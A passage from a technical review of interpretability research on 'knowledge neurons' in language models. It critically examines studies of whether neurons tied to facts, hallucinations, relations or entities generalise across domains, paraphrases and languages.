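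Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tried a much wider range of tasks. They trained a classifier on each of six domains, tested each classifier on all six, and repeated this for five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. For example, if two false answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two true answers score 0.7 and 0.2, the false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the classifier tends to score true answers higher than false ones.

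The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as a loss of about 28% of the classifiers' power to discriminate, but they measure the loss from zero. Guessing would score 0.5, and measured from that baseline, the classifiers lost nearly 80% of their advantage. The table gives averages over the five models, and the last column is calculated from the study's results for each pair of domains.

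| Domain | Task | Classifier trained on this domain | Average of the other five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer a trivia question in free text | 0.861 | 0.536 |
| Law | Choose a court's holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.597 |
| Finance | Label the sentiment of a phrase, three labels | 0.811 | 0.568 |
| Science | Choose an answer from four options | 0.802 | 0.590 |
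| Morality | Judge an action, two labels | 0.846 | 0.574 |
| Code | Decide whether code is vulnerable, two labels | 0.585 | 0.515 |

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different areas of knowledge. But the domains also differ in the task and the form of the answer, and the best transfer was between the only two multiple-choice tasks. The classifier trained on law scored 0.698 on science, and the one trained on science scored 0.722 on law. They suggest this is because both fields require structured reasoning. The shared format seems at least as likely an explanation, especially since Gao and colleagues found good transfer from trivia to biomedicine when both used open questions. Also, most people would not call it a hallucination when a model labels a neutral financial phrase as positive.

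Some classifiers did worse than guessing. In one model, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that neurons linked to errors in one domain are linked to correct answers in the other. A simpler possibility is that the classifier had learned to recognise which of two labels the model chose. If the model's mistakes were mostly "yes" for code and mostly "no" for morality, the classifier would tend to mistake correct moral judgements for errors, and errors for correct judgements. Some results are also noisy, since the test sets contained between 26 and 264 answers. On the smallest test set, which contained moral judgements, the classifier trained on trivia scored 0.876, while the one trained on moral judgements scored 0.805.

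Setting the neurons to zero in three of the models changed the rate of wrong answers by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Neurons can therefore predict errors quite well within a dataset without doing much to cause them. The same gap between the activation claim and the causal claim exists for knowledge neurons.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) avoided the problem of format by using three datasets of open questions: trivia, biomedicine and web searches. It ran the search separately on each dataset and compared the neurons. The search selected ten of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 feed-forward neurons for trivia, eight for biomedicine and four for web searches. Trivia and biomedicine shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce. Trivia and web searches shared one, and biomedicine and web searches shared none.

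Even so, every classifier did better than chance on every other dataset, including those for biomedicine and web searches, probably because many neurons carry nearly the same information. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that was not selected. A method that penalises using many neurons will keep one from such a group and drop the others, and a small change in the data can alter which one it keeps. When Cavus and colleagues repeated the search on resampled versions of a single dataset, the overlap between the selected sets averaged only 0.45 to 0.69, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap of 0.29 between trivia and biomedicine seems less low when compared with that range instead of with 1.

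*Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026) describes neurons whose activation stays above average, or stays below it, across domains, and reports that removing them substantially harms performance. The search selected neurons for this consistency, so finding it is unsurprising. The harm is more informative, but neurons that a model needs for tasks in many domains are unlikely to be specific to one fact.

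Knowledge neurons should be less affected by arbitrary choices between similar neurons. Dai and colleagues' search keeps every neuron that passes the cut-offs, so it would normally keep or remove both of two near-duplicates with similar effects. If they were near a cut-off, though, a slight change in the prompts could make the search keep only one. If the search returned different neurons for a reworded or translated fact, researchers would need to check whether the old neurons had stopped affecting the answer or had only just missed a cut-off.

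## Whether a fact keeps its neurons when reworded or translated

Dai and colleagues' search keeps only neurons that recur across most wordings of a fact, so it can't show whether a fact's neurons change with the wording. *Knowledge Localization* examines what the search finds before this filter. The researchers searched separately with each wording of 27,610 facts from ParaRel in the decoder models GPT-2, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, then compared the neurons found across wordings. If a fact has a fixed set of neurons, every wording should lead to roughly the same ones.

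### A score for agreement between wordings

The consistency score has a strict and a relaxed form:

strict score = neurons found with every wording ÷ neurons found with at least one wording

relaxed score = neurons found with more than one wording ÷ neurons found with at least one wording

Suppose three wordings of the Dublin fact lead to the neuron sets {a, b, c}, {a, d} and {e, f}. None of the six different neurons is in all three sets, so the strict score is 0. Neuron a is in two of them, so the relaxed score is 1/6, or about 0.17. The researchers used the relaxed form, which allows for errors in the search, and called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. The example therefore counts as consistent, even though the third wording shares no neurons with the other two.

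They repeated the analysis with three search methods: the integrated gradients method of Dai and colleagues, and two variants that compare the prompt with a version with one word replaced. The table gives the results for the 0.1 threshold. The average scores are for the first method.

| Model | Inconsistent by the first method | Inconsistent by all three methods | Average score, consistent facts | Average score, inconsistent facts |
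|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44% | 42% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 60% | 55% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 84% | 77% | 0.16 | 0.03 |

The three methods are closely related, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Their agreement also depends on the threshold. When an algorithm chose the threshold that best separated high scores from low ones, all three methods agreed on 53% of facts in GPT-2 and 70% in each LLaMA model. Such an algorithm returns two groups even if the scores vary smoothly. T-tests showed that the two groups have different average scores, but splitting any list of numbers at a threshold would give the same result.

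The low scores of the "consistent" facts are more informative than the split. Their average was about 0.2, so roughly four fifths of a typical fact's neurons appeared with only one wording.

But a fact can have a low score even when some of its neurons appear for every wording. Suppose each of nine wordings leads to the same four neurons, plus five that no other wording shares. The score is the four shared neurons divided by all 49 neurons found, or 0.08, so the fact counts as inconsistent. Dai and colleagues' second stage would remove the unshared neurons.

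Some of the inconsistency may also come from facts the models haven't learned. The researchers describe dropping two relations that had no paraphrases, but they don't mention dropping facts that a model gets wrong. For one of their inconsistent examples, (Christoph Ahlhaus, position, mayor), the model's answer before any editing was that Ahlhaus was mayor of Bremerhaven, but he had been mayor of Hamburg. That answer may have been a guess, and there is little reason to expect a guess to rely on the same neurons in every wording. The researchers speculate that well-learned facts are the consistent ones. Unlearned facts can't be the whole explanation, though, because LLaMA3-8b has surely learned more of these facts than GPT-2 and has far more inconsistent ones. It also has about twelve times as many neurons, so different wordings have more chances to pick out different neurons.

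### Erasing the neurons of one wording

Removing neurons gives better evidence than comparing lists of them. The researchers erased neurons by setting their weights to zero, then checked whether the model still gave the right answer. For each fact, they tried erasing the neurons found with one wording and, separately, those found with any wording. They later added a third set, chosen for consistency across wordings.

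The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8b. The third and fourth columns give the share of prompts on which the model no longer gave the correct answer. The fifth gives the share of unrelated prompts that it still answered correctly. The last gives the rise in perplexity on a few Wikipedia passages.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Lost, same wording | Lost, other wordings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
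|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | One wording's | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Consistent | All wordings' | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | One wording's | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | All wordings' | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Inconsistent | Chosen for consistency | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found with one wording hardly affected the other wordings. Erasing the neurons found with all the wordings did affect them, but it also doubled the model's perplexity and made it lose half of its answers to unrelated questions. The same contrast appeared in GPT-2, where erasure carried over to other wordings at a rate of 0.09 for inconsistent facts and 0.47 for consistent ones.

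The consistent facts support Dai and colleagues more than the facts' scores suggest. In LLaMA3-8b, the average score was only 0.16, yet erasing the neurons found with one wording removed the answer from other wordings just as often as from the original. The few neurons that recur across wordings therefore seem to account for most of the effect, as the original search assumes.

The results for the same wording are a problem for both groups, because LLaMA3-8b kept the right answer about two thirds of the time without these neurons, even on the exact prompt used to find them. The neurons often affect an answer without being necessary for it.

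The researchers also tried replacing facts by subtracting twice the old answer's word vector from each neuron's weights and adding twice the new answer's. The results were similar. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, changing one wording's neurons produced the new answer in 29% of cases for that wording and 8% for the others.

### Whether neurons belong to the question

Based on these results, the researchers propose "query localisation". They argue that, for inconsistent facts, the neurons involved depend on how the question is worded, and the model's attention layers select the right neurons for each question. So "The capital of Ireland is ___" and "Ireland has its capital in ___" could produce "Dublin" through different neurons.

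To test the first part, they suppressed and amplified several sets of neurons while the model answered one wording. The neurons found with that wording had a large effect. For inconsistent facts, the combined set of neurons found with the other wordings had a much smaller effect, and the neurons common to all the other wordings had an especially small one. This last result is almost guaranteed, because inconsistent facts have few or no such common neurons to suppress. The weaker effect of the combined set is better evidence, because that set is usually larger than the set found with the tested wording.

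For the second part, they reduced attention to the places in the prompt that received the most of it. The neurons identified for that wording became less active and the answer became less probable, while other neurons changed little. This is compatible with selection, but a simpler explanation also fits. Attention brings information about "Ireland" to the end of the prompt, so reducing it should make any neuron that responds to that information less active. The experiment shows that the neurons depend on attention, which was never really in doubt, but gives little evidence on whether attention selects between alternative stores of the same fact.

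The researchers then used consistency to choose better neurons to edit. Their new score is

0.7 × average attribution score − 0.3 × standard deviation

where both are taken over all the wordings of a fact. A neuron that scores 0.4 on each of five wordings gets 0.28. One that scores 1 on a single wording and 0 on the other four has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so it gets only 0.02. As the table shows, erasing the neurons with the highest new scores removed the answer from other wordings at a rate of 0.30, compared with 0.04 before, and did little other damage. The gain persisted when the researchers edited 100 facts in sequence, with an average of 0.41 compared with 0.08.

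The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old method, whose search used only one wording, so its 0.04 comes from wordings outside that search. The new score uses every wording, and the researchers did not test it on any held-back ones.

The result also counts against query localisation. If the neurons for an inconsistent fact belonged to separate questions, no small set should have worked across wordings without much damage, but this one worked about as well as the neurons of consistent facts. Perhaps inconsistent facts do have shared neurons, which contribute moderately to every wording but never rank near the top for any. Dai and colleagues' second stage also looks for neurons that matter across wordings, so the experiments are a strong argument against locating a fact with a single prompt but a weaker one against the original method as a whole.

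### Several sets of neurons for one fact

The same research group has suggested another reason why removing neurons so often fails. A model may have several sets of neurons that can each produce a fact, so that when one set is removed, another takes over. Chen, Cao and colleagues (*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, 2023) call these degenerate knowledge neurons, borrowing a term from biology for different structures that can do the same job. The sets also contribute to other facts, so deleting one might harm those facts.

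Their first search looked only for pairs of neurons that made little difference when suppressed individually but a large difference when suppressed together. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, extended the idea to sets of any size. They grouped a fact's knowledge neurons by the strength of the connections between them, then kept the groups that could sustain the answer when active. This is a simplification because it treats neurons in different layers as directly connected, when in a transformer they interact through the residual stream.

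The researchers then suppressed the groups one after another in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b. The probability of the answer fell by less than 20% while at least one group remained, and by roughly 40% to 60% once all were suppressed.

A sudden drop like this doesn't require separate copies of the fact. A model turns scores into probabilities, and when the right answer has a large lead over its rivals, losing part of that lead barely changes its probability. Suppose the answer leads a single rival by 6 points, and three groups of neurons supply 2 points each. Removing the groups one at a time lowers the answer's probability from 99.8% to 98.2%, then 88.1%, then 50%. The relative fall is 12% with one group left and 50% with none, much like the published pattern, although each group supplied only a third of the lead. This explanation works only where the model starts out confident, so it may not cover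 every fact. Some of the pattern is also unsurprising because the search selected groups that could sustain the answer.

Redundancy and query localisation make different predictions when two wordings of a fact lead to two different sets of neurons. The table shows what each predicts will happen while the model answers the second wording.

| Neurons suppressed | If each set belongs to its wording | If the sets back each other up |
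|---|---|---|
| First wording's | Little effect | Little effect |
| Second wording's | Answer lost | Little effect |
| Both | Answer lost, as with the second set alone | Answer lost |

The erasure experiments in *Knowledge Localization* come close to this test. For inconsistent facts, erasing the union of all the wordings' neurons instead of just one wording's raised the loss on the original wording from 0.50 to 0.65 in GPT-2, from 0.36 to 0.44 in LLaMA2-7b and from 0.34 to 0.36 in LLaMA3-8b. GPT-2 therefore shows some sign of backup between wordings, and LLaMA3-8b almost none. LLaMA3-8b usually kept its answer even with every set erased, so something outside the sets found by the search produced the answer. Neither theory in its simple form explains this, but it would make sense if a fact were spread over many neurons with small effects.

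*Cracking Factual Knowledge* also includes a rare experiment with text that isn't a template. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn dated facts into short passages, with false answers so that the facts would be new to the models, and trained the models on them. They then measured the overlap between the neurons that changed most and the degenerate neurons they had found using fill-in-the-blank prompts for an earlier year. It was 80% in GPT-2 and 82% in LLaMA2-7b, against 3% and 0.6% for random neurons. This suggests that the neurons found with the prompts also matter when a model learns from prose. But training tends to change a neuron's output weights more when the neuron is highly active, and active neurons also tend to get higher attribution scores. Comparing against other highly active neurons, rather than random ones, would have been a much stricter test.

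### The same fact in another language

Translation keeps the fact the same but changes almost every word, so it is a harder test than paraphrase. The test is hardest when the answer is also written differently, as in Chinese.

In *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, the researchers searched for each fact's neurons in English and in Chinese, using multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, and called neurons that appeared in both searches language-independent. They then suppressed and amplified three sets: the language-independent neurons, the neurons found with the other language, and both languages' neurons, one language after the other.

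They measured success by dividing the average change in the probability of the chosen fact by the average change for an unrelated fact. They calculated this ratio for suppression and for amplification, then added the two. A total of 2 means that, overall, the interventions affected the chosen fact no more than an unrelated one.

| Neurons changed | English facts, m-BERT | English facts, m-GPT | Chinese facts, m-BERT | Chinese facts, m-GPT |
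|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Found with the other language | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Both languages' in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

Neurons found in one language were barely specific to the same fact in the other, with totals between 2.14 and 2.40. The shared neurons did much better on Chinese facts but only slightly better on English ones. Chen and colleagues argue that changing each language's neurons in turn can work worse than changing the shared ones. This was true for Chinese, but changing them in turn worked considerably better for English.

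Overlap between lists also needs a baseline, because two languages could share neurons that help with almost any question. *Language Representation Projection* (2023) provides one for multilingual BERT. English and Chinese neurons overlapped considerably more for the same relation than for different relations. This makes it unlikely that the shared neurons are all general-purpose, although they could still be neurons for capitals in general rather than for Dublin specifically. The overlap also grew when the researchers shifted the model's vectors for non-English text towards those for English. Part of the difference between languages may therefore come from how the model represents the question before the feed-forward neurons are involved.

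A single translated prompt can mislead in the same way as a single English one. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) addresses both problems with a dataset of 7,849 facts in seven languages and more than 170,000 prompts, or about three wordings per fact in each language. Researchers can therefore check whether a fact's neurons differ more between English and Chinese than between two English wordings. Without that comparison, they could easily mistake the effect of rewording for an effect of language.

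Guerin, Nefdt and Chemla (2025), in *Qualifying Knowledge and Knowledge Sharing in Multilingual Models*, tested the most languages. They built Multi-ParaRel, which has parallel prompts and paraphrases in ten languages, and examined Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons in BERT, OPT, Llama and Gemma. They also used unnatural prompts, such as the nonsense strings that the AutoPrompt algorithm produces. They found an "unprecedented overlap", with some neurons common to all ten languages. They took this as a sign of a retrieval system that is partly independent of language.

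This seems to conflict with the very small overlap between languages that Chen, Dejl and Toni found in Llama-2-7B. One likely reason is that they filtered out neurons that mattered for many questions. If the neurons shared across languages are also shared across many facts, this filter would remove most of them.

Guerin and colleagues also point out that to complete "The capital of France is ___", a model has to represent France and Paris, the relation between them, and the structure and language of the prompt. Some of the neurons they examined represent an entity, while others are harder to interpret and have several unrelated roles. An entity neuron could be found in all ten languages without storing any fact. A neuron for Ireland would probably help the model complete "La capitale de l'Irlande est ___", but it would also help with prompts about Ireland's currency. Overlap between languages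 therefore shows that a neuron doesn't depend on English wording, but not whether it is specific to the fact.

In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that a model can answer consistently across languages without sharing internal representations between them, and that sharing is greatest between languages with the same script. Results for English and French may therefore be a poor guide to results for English and Chinese.

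Interventions on larger groups of neurons carry over more clearly. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* used English prompts to find 3,000 neurons for each relation in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Deactivating them lowered accuracy in nearly all of the five other languages tested (German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese). The paper suggests that the model converts questions into something close to English in its middle layers, so deactivating neurons found with English prompts affects every language. But deactivating 3,000 neurons for a whole relation is very different from deactivating four neurons for one fact.

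### Using translation to locate a fact

*Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) uses inconsistent answers across languages, which most studies treat as a problem, to find the parts of a model that a fact depends on. If a model answers a question correctly in Romanian and wrongly in Bengali, the parts it uses only in Romanian are good candidates.

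A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network in each block with many small ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token. The two models in the study, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, have 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use eight per token.

The researchers asked the models difficult factual questions in 12, 31 or 42 languages, depending on the dataset. For each question, they looked for experts that the router weighted more heavily in the languages where the model answered correctly. They excluded the first and last few layers and any expert that was prominent across many questions, subtracted each language's usual weights, and kept at most 25 experts per question. They then switched those experts off and asked the question again. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

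| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row gives a comparison that many studies of knowledge neurons lack. Removing the experts found for one question harmed answers to another question little more than removing random experts did, so the large effect in the first row is fairly specific. The test is also less circular than the suppression tests on BERT, because the method selects experts by how the model uses them rather than by the effect of removing them.

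The effect did not always reach every language. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in all languages for only 69 of 381 questions. Bandarkar and colleagues tested the experts in the same languages they had used to find them. Choosing the experts using 30 languages and testing them in another would show more directly whether they generalise.

One experiment compared translation with paraphrase on 250 questions. With 11 English wordings instead of 31 languages, the share of answers lost fell from 50.1% to 34.5% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 34.5% to 18.2% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method also found experts for fewer questions, 47 instead of 125 in GLM-4.5-Air and 56 instead of 102 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. There were fewer English wordings than languages, and they produced fewer disagreements for the method to learn from. But Qwen3-30B-A3B still answered half of the questions correctly in some English wordings and wrongly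 in others, so sensitivity to wording is not confined to old models like BERT.

Experts are much larger than neurons. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B contains between four and five million weights, and the method switched off about 17 experts per question, so the result doesn't show that a handful of neurons holds a fact in every language. The experts may not hold the fact either, because the researchers averaged the router's weights over the whole text, including the model's answer. An expert that helps to write "Homo habilis" would therefore look important whenever the model got that answer right. Bandarkar and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish an expert that stores a fact from one that helps to retrieve it. When they made the router favour the chosen experts in every language, the models' answers did not improve, which suggests that the experts depend on information from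 elsewhere in the model.

The method also can't be used on a fact that a model gets right in every language, because there are no failures to compare. When a model was right in more than 80% of languages, switching off the experts was markedly less effective, possibly because the model had other ways to reach the answer. Widely known facts, such as the capital of Ireland, are likely to be in this group. Models answer these facts reliably, which makes them convenient for studying knowledge neurons but may also make them the hardest to trace to a few components.

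## What the neurons respond to: facts, relations, entities or word patterns

Neuron 1122 was found with prompts about Dublin, Baku and a composer's birthplace, so it responds to something broader than a single fact. It could respond to the relation between countries and capitals, or to any point in a sentence where a city name is likely to come next. The neuron would be active on different unseen texts in each case, so how far a neuron should generalise depends on what it responds to.

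Researchers have argued for four alternatives to the view that these neurons respond to single facts. The neurons may respond to patterns of words, to relations or to entities such as Ireland, or they may have a general function that has little to do with what a text is about.

### Word patterns

If a Dublin neuron responds to a pattern of words, it should be active wherever the words that usually surround "Dublin" appear, even when the answer is different. "The capital of Northern Ireland is ___" would be a good test, because the answer is Belfast but the sentence contains every word of the Dublin prompt. A neuron for the pattern should be almost as active there as on the Dublin prompt, while a neuron for the fact should be much less active.

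Niu and colleagues studied this possibility using a grammatical task, which doesn't require recalling a fact. They ran Dai and colleagues' search on BERT with "this", "that", "these" and "those" as the missing words, in 1,000 sentences such as "Carl cures ___ horses". The sentences yielded 283 combinations of one of these words with a noun. They put each combination into all 1,000 sentences and searched for its neurons, much as Dai and colleagues had searched with several wordings of a fact.

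One neuron in layer 10 appeared for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Another, in layer 9, appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". Neither appeared for combinations of the other grammatical number.

When the researchers suppressed the plural neuron, BERT gave lower probabilities to "two", "both", "several" and "various", none of which they had used to find the neuron. Most singular words became more probable, and words that go equally well with singular and plural nouns changed little. The neuron's effect therefore extended beyond the two words used to find it to a whole grammatical category.

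But "scattered" also became less probable. It can grammatically precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but it appears mostly before plurals. Other words that favour singular or plural nouns without requiring them, such as "all", showed a similar but weaker effect. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar, and they extend this conclusion to facts.

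The experiment weakens one argument for knowledge neurons, because it shows that finding only a few high-scoring neurons is not evidence that they have anything to do with a fact. The search returns a handful of neurons in the top layers for both plurals and capitals, with similar settings. To narrow the results to between two and five neurons, Niu and colleagues required a neuron to pass on 62% to 78% of the prompts in six sets of determiner sentences, and on 52% to 81% of the prompts for six ParaRel relations.

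The factual neurons may still respond to more than word patterns. The Dublin neurons respond unevenly to web texts that all name Dublin and Ireland, which is evidence against the simplest pattern, the two names appearing together. The uneven response would still fit a pattern that also includes the word "capital".

Niu and colleagues also point out that suppressing the neuron changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. This shows that the choices depend little on the neuron, but it doesn't show what the neuron responds to. BERT chose correctly in at least 97% of cases before suppression, and the plural ending of a word like "horses" is a strong cue that many other neurons could use. Niu and colleagues provide stronger evidence against calling these patterns knowledge when they test edits with reversed sentences and synonyms.

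### Relations

A neuron that responds to the capital relation should be active on "The capital of Portugal is ___" and on prompts about countries that weren't used to find it, but not on "The currency of Ireland is ___". Dai and colleagues' results are compatible with such neurons, because facts with the same relation often shared neurons.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* reports a direct search for such neurons in two Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The 12 relations included companies and their chief executives, people and their occupations, and stars and their constellations. The researchers selected neurons by their activity instead of by attribution scores. For each relation, they took prompts that the model answered correctly and added four times as many prompts about other relations. For each neuron, they then sorted all the prompts by its average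 output and checked whether those about the relation came first. They took the 3,000 neurons that best separated the two groups of prompts as the relation's neurons.

The researchers count every output of a feed-forward layer's three weight matrices as a neuron, which is a looser definition than usual. The smaller model has 835,584 neurons by this count, so 3,000 is about 0.4% of the total. Most of the 3,000 were in the middle layers, whereas BERT's knowledge neurons are near the top.

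Switching off a relation's neurons lowered accuracy for most relations on 50 facts held out from the search, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The researchers argue that the drop must come from the relation, because the held-out facts shared no subjects with those used in the search. But the prompts also shared their wording. If every prompt about a chief executive has the form "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:", neurons that respond to the word "CEO" would give the same result. The neurons also affected results for prompts translated into nearly all the other languages tested, which partly answers this objection.

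The neurons did not affect all facts equally. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while the model still answered about 20% of questions about occupations with 50,000 off. The effect also built up gradually. Across the 12 relations, the smaller model answered 103 questions correctly with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000 off. When the researchers switched off only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of the 103. It failed on the other 78 only when the first 1,000 were off as well.

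Facts that survived generally appeared more often in Dolma, a large open text collection, but the difference was statistically significant only for the 13-billion-parameter model. Testing on well-known facts may therefore underestimate how much these neurons matter for obscure ones.

The boundaries between relations were much less clear. The sets of neurons for people's mothers and fathers shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, partly because the two sets of facts were about many of the same people. Switching off the neurons for a person's sport harmed answers about their playing position, but not the reverse. In the smaller model, accuracy on questions about mothers even rose when the researchers switched off the neurons of five of the other 11 relations. Few of these side effects were the same in both models, so researchers can probably learn little about one model's relation neurons from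 a map of another's.

Part of the overlap may come from the kinds of thing a relation connects. The researchers repeated the search for concepts such as "company" and "city" and found that the neurons for a company's headquarters overlapped with those for cities. Most neurons, however, belonged to either a relation or a concept, not both. BERT's neuron 1122 looks more like a concept neuron, since capitals and birthplaces are different relations whose answers are often cities.

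Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. They found that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, so a fixed count of 3,000 is somewhat arbitrary, and that measuring a different internal signal identifies different neurons. The overlap between relations also remained when shared subjects could not explain it.

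The earlier search had found only a moderate effect for the relation between products and the companies that make them. Hirlimann and colleagues attribute this to the category mixing too many different things. When they switched off neurons for car companies alone, the effect was much stronger. A relation in a database may therefore not be a category that the model uses, and a failure to find its neurons may reflect how the database was organised.

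They describe this part of the work as preliminary, and the result may have another explanation. There are few car companies, and the earlier study suggested that relations with fewer distinct answers depend on fewer neurons. Narrowing the category may therefore have made the answers easier to disrupt without bringing the category any closer to the model's own organisation. Comparing car companies with an arbitrary group of products that has equally few manufacturers would be a good check.

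Relation neurons are also probably not the only parts of a model that represent relations. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the contributions of attention heads. It cites earlier work in which researchers separated relation information from subject information at the last token and moved the relation information to another prompt.

### Entities

A neuron for Ireland should be active on any text that mentions the country, whether the text is about its capital, its currency or its rugby team. It should also respond to other names for Ireland and to misspellings, but not to Portugal. Such a neuron would generalise very well to web text, but we could learn almost nothing from its activity about whether the text states a particular fact.

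Yona and colleagues call these neurons entity cells. They searched for them in seven models, using 200 popular people, places, films and other entities. The prompts had the form "The origin of Donald Trump" or "The location of Donald Trump", so the entity stayed the same while the question varied. For each neuron, they recorded the activation at the last token of the name and standardised it using 399 unrelated prompts. They then calculated

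stability score = (average activation)² ÷ standard deviation

and took the highest-scoring neuron as the entity's cell. The score favours neurons that are both highly active and steady across prompts.

The search used only two prompts per entity, which makes it hard to judge how steady a neuron's activation is. Suppose one neuron has standardised activations of 10 and 14, and another has 3.0 and 3.1. The first scores 12² ÷ 2 = 72 and the second scores 3.05² ÷ 0.05 = 186, so the less active neuron ranks higher because its two values happen to be close. With about half a million neurons in the model, some such coincidences are almost certain. The search therefore only finds candidates, and the case for entity cells depends on the interventions that followed.

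The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where reversing the neuron's activation substantially reduced recall about the entity in 131 of 200 cases without generally disrupting the model. As with the Obama neuron, the researchers multiplied activations by numbers as low as −3. This is more drastic than setting them to zero, because at −3 the neuron subtracts three times its usual output vector. That could erase a representation of Obama that other neurons had built, so the drop in recall doesn't show that the model needs this neuron to recall facts about him.

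In the opposite test, the researchers hid the name and switched on a cell. The success rate was 63.3% with the correct cell and 1.8% with the wrong cell or none. But they tested only the 131 cells that had passed, and counted only the 109 of 262 questions where the right answer was among the model's top five guesses when the name was shown. For each entity they also chose the best of nine strengths, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, which they acknowledge may make the result too favourable. The gap between the correct cell and the wrong one is still very large.

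Yona and colleagues argue that the cells represent an entity's identity and not the spelling of its name. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. The FBI's acronym and full name also shared a cell, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. The examples are impressive but cover only three entities.

The full list of cells is less consistent. The city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The researchers measured activation at the last word of each name, which is the same within each pair, so these cells may respond to the word more than to the entity. But Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, so sharing a last word isn't always enough for two names to have the same cell.

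Ordinary instruction training hardly changed the cells. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top cell as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities. Results for other model families were much weaker.

| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test, of 200 | Of these, cells that also passed the injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
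| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In the four other models, only 30% to 50% of the spelling variants, acronyms and translations tested identified the same neuron. In OLMo-7B, suppressing an entity's neuron also harmed recall about the comparison entity. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data could explain why Qwen2.5-7B differs from the others. Their method selects one neuron per entity, so it would miss entities that a model represents with several neurons together.

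Entity cells are unlikely to be the same kind of neuron as BERT's knowledge neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of entity cells were in the first six layers rather than near the top, and the researchers found them at the entity's name rather than at the blank. A model could easily have both kinds, with early neurons that identify Ireland and later ones that help produce the name of its capital. Guerin and colleagues also found more than one kind of neuron in a study of ten languages.

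Qwen2.5-7B's cell for Dublin, neuron 3121 in layer 4, passed the suppression test. It would probably be active both in a travel blog that calls Dublin the capital and in one that only recommends its pubs. It would therefore not satisfy the activation claim for the capital fact, even if it were active at every mention of Dublin on the web.

### General routing

Finally, the neurons may have a general function that is useful in almost every sentence, such as making common words more or less likely. They would then be active on texts about Dublin, Jupiter and gold alike, and their activity would depend more on how predictable the next word is than on the text's subject.

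Balogh makes this case for the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, using 512,000 tokens from Wikipedia articles. Balogh describes 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons as a routing system. Seven of them are each active on 79% to 91% of tokens and seem to indicate ordinary, predictable text. The layer raised the probability of the correct next token by an average of 18.7 percentage points when none of the seven was active, and lowered it by 2 points when all seven were. The other 20 have various functions, including making words like "the" and "in" more likely, making wrong candidates less likely, and marking the ends of paragraphs.

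Balogh then calculated attribution scores for 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to this group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Balogh acknowledges that this comparison exaggerates the overlap, because attribution methods select influential neurons and these are influential everywhere. The same neurons recur across unrelated facts, which is better evidence that they don't store any particular one.

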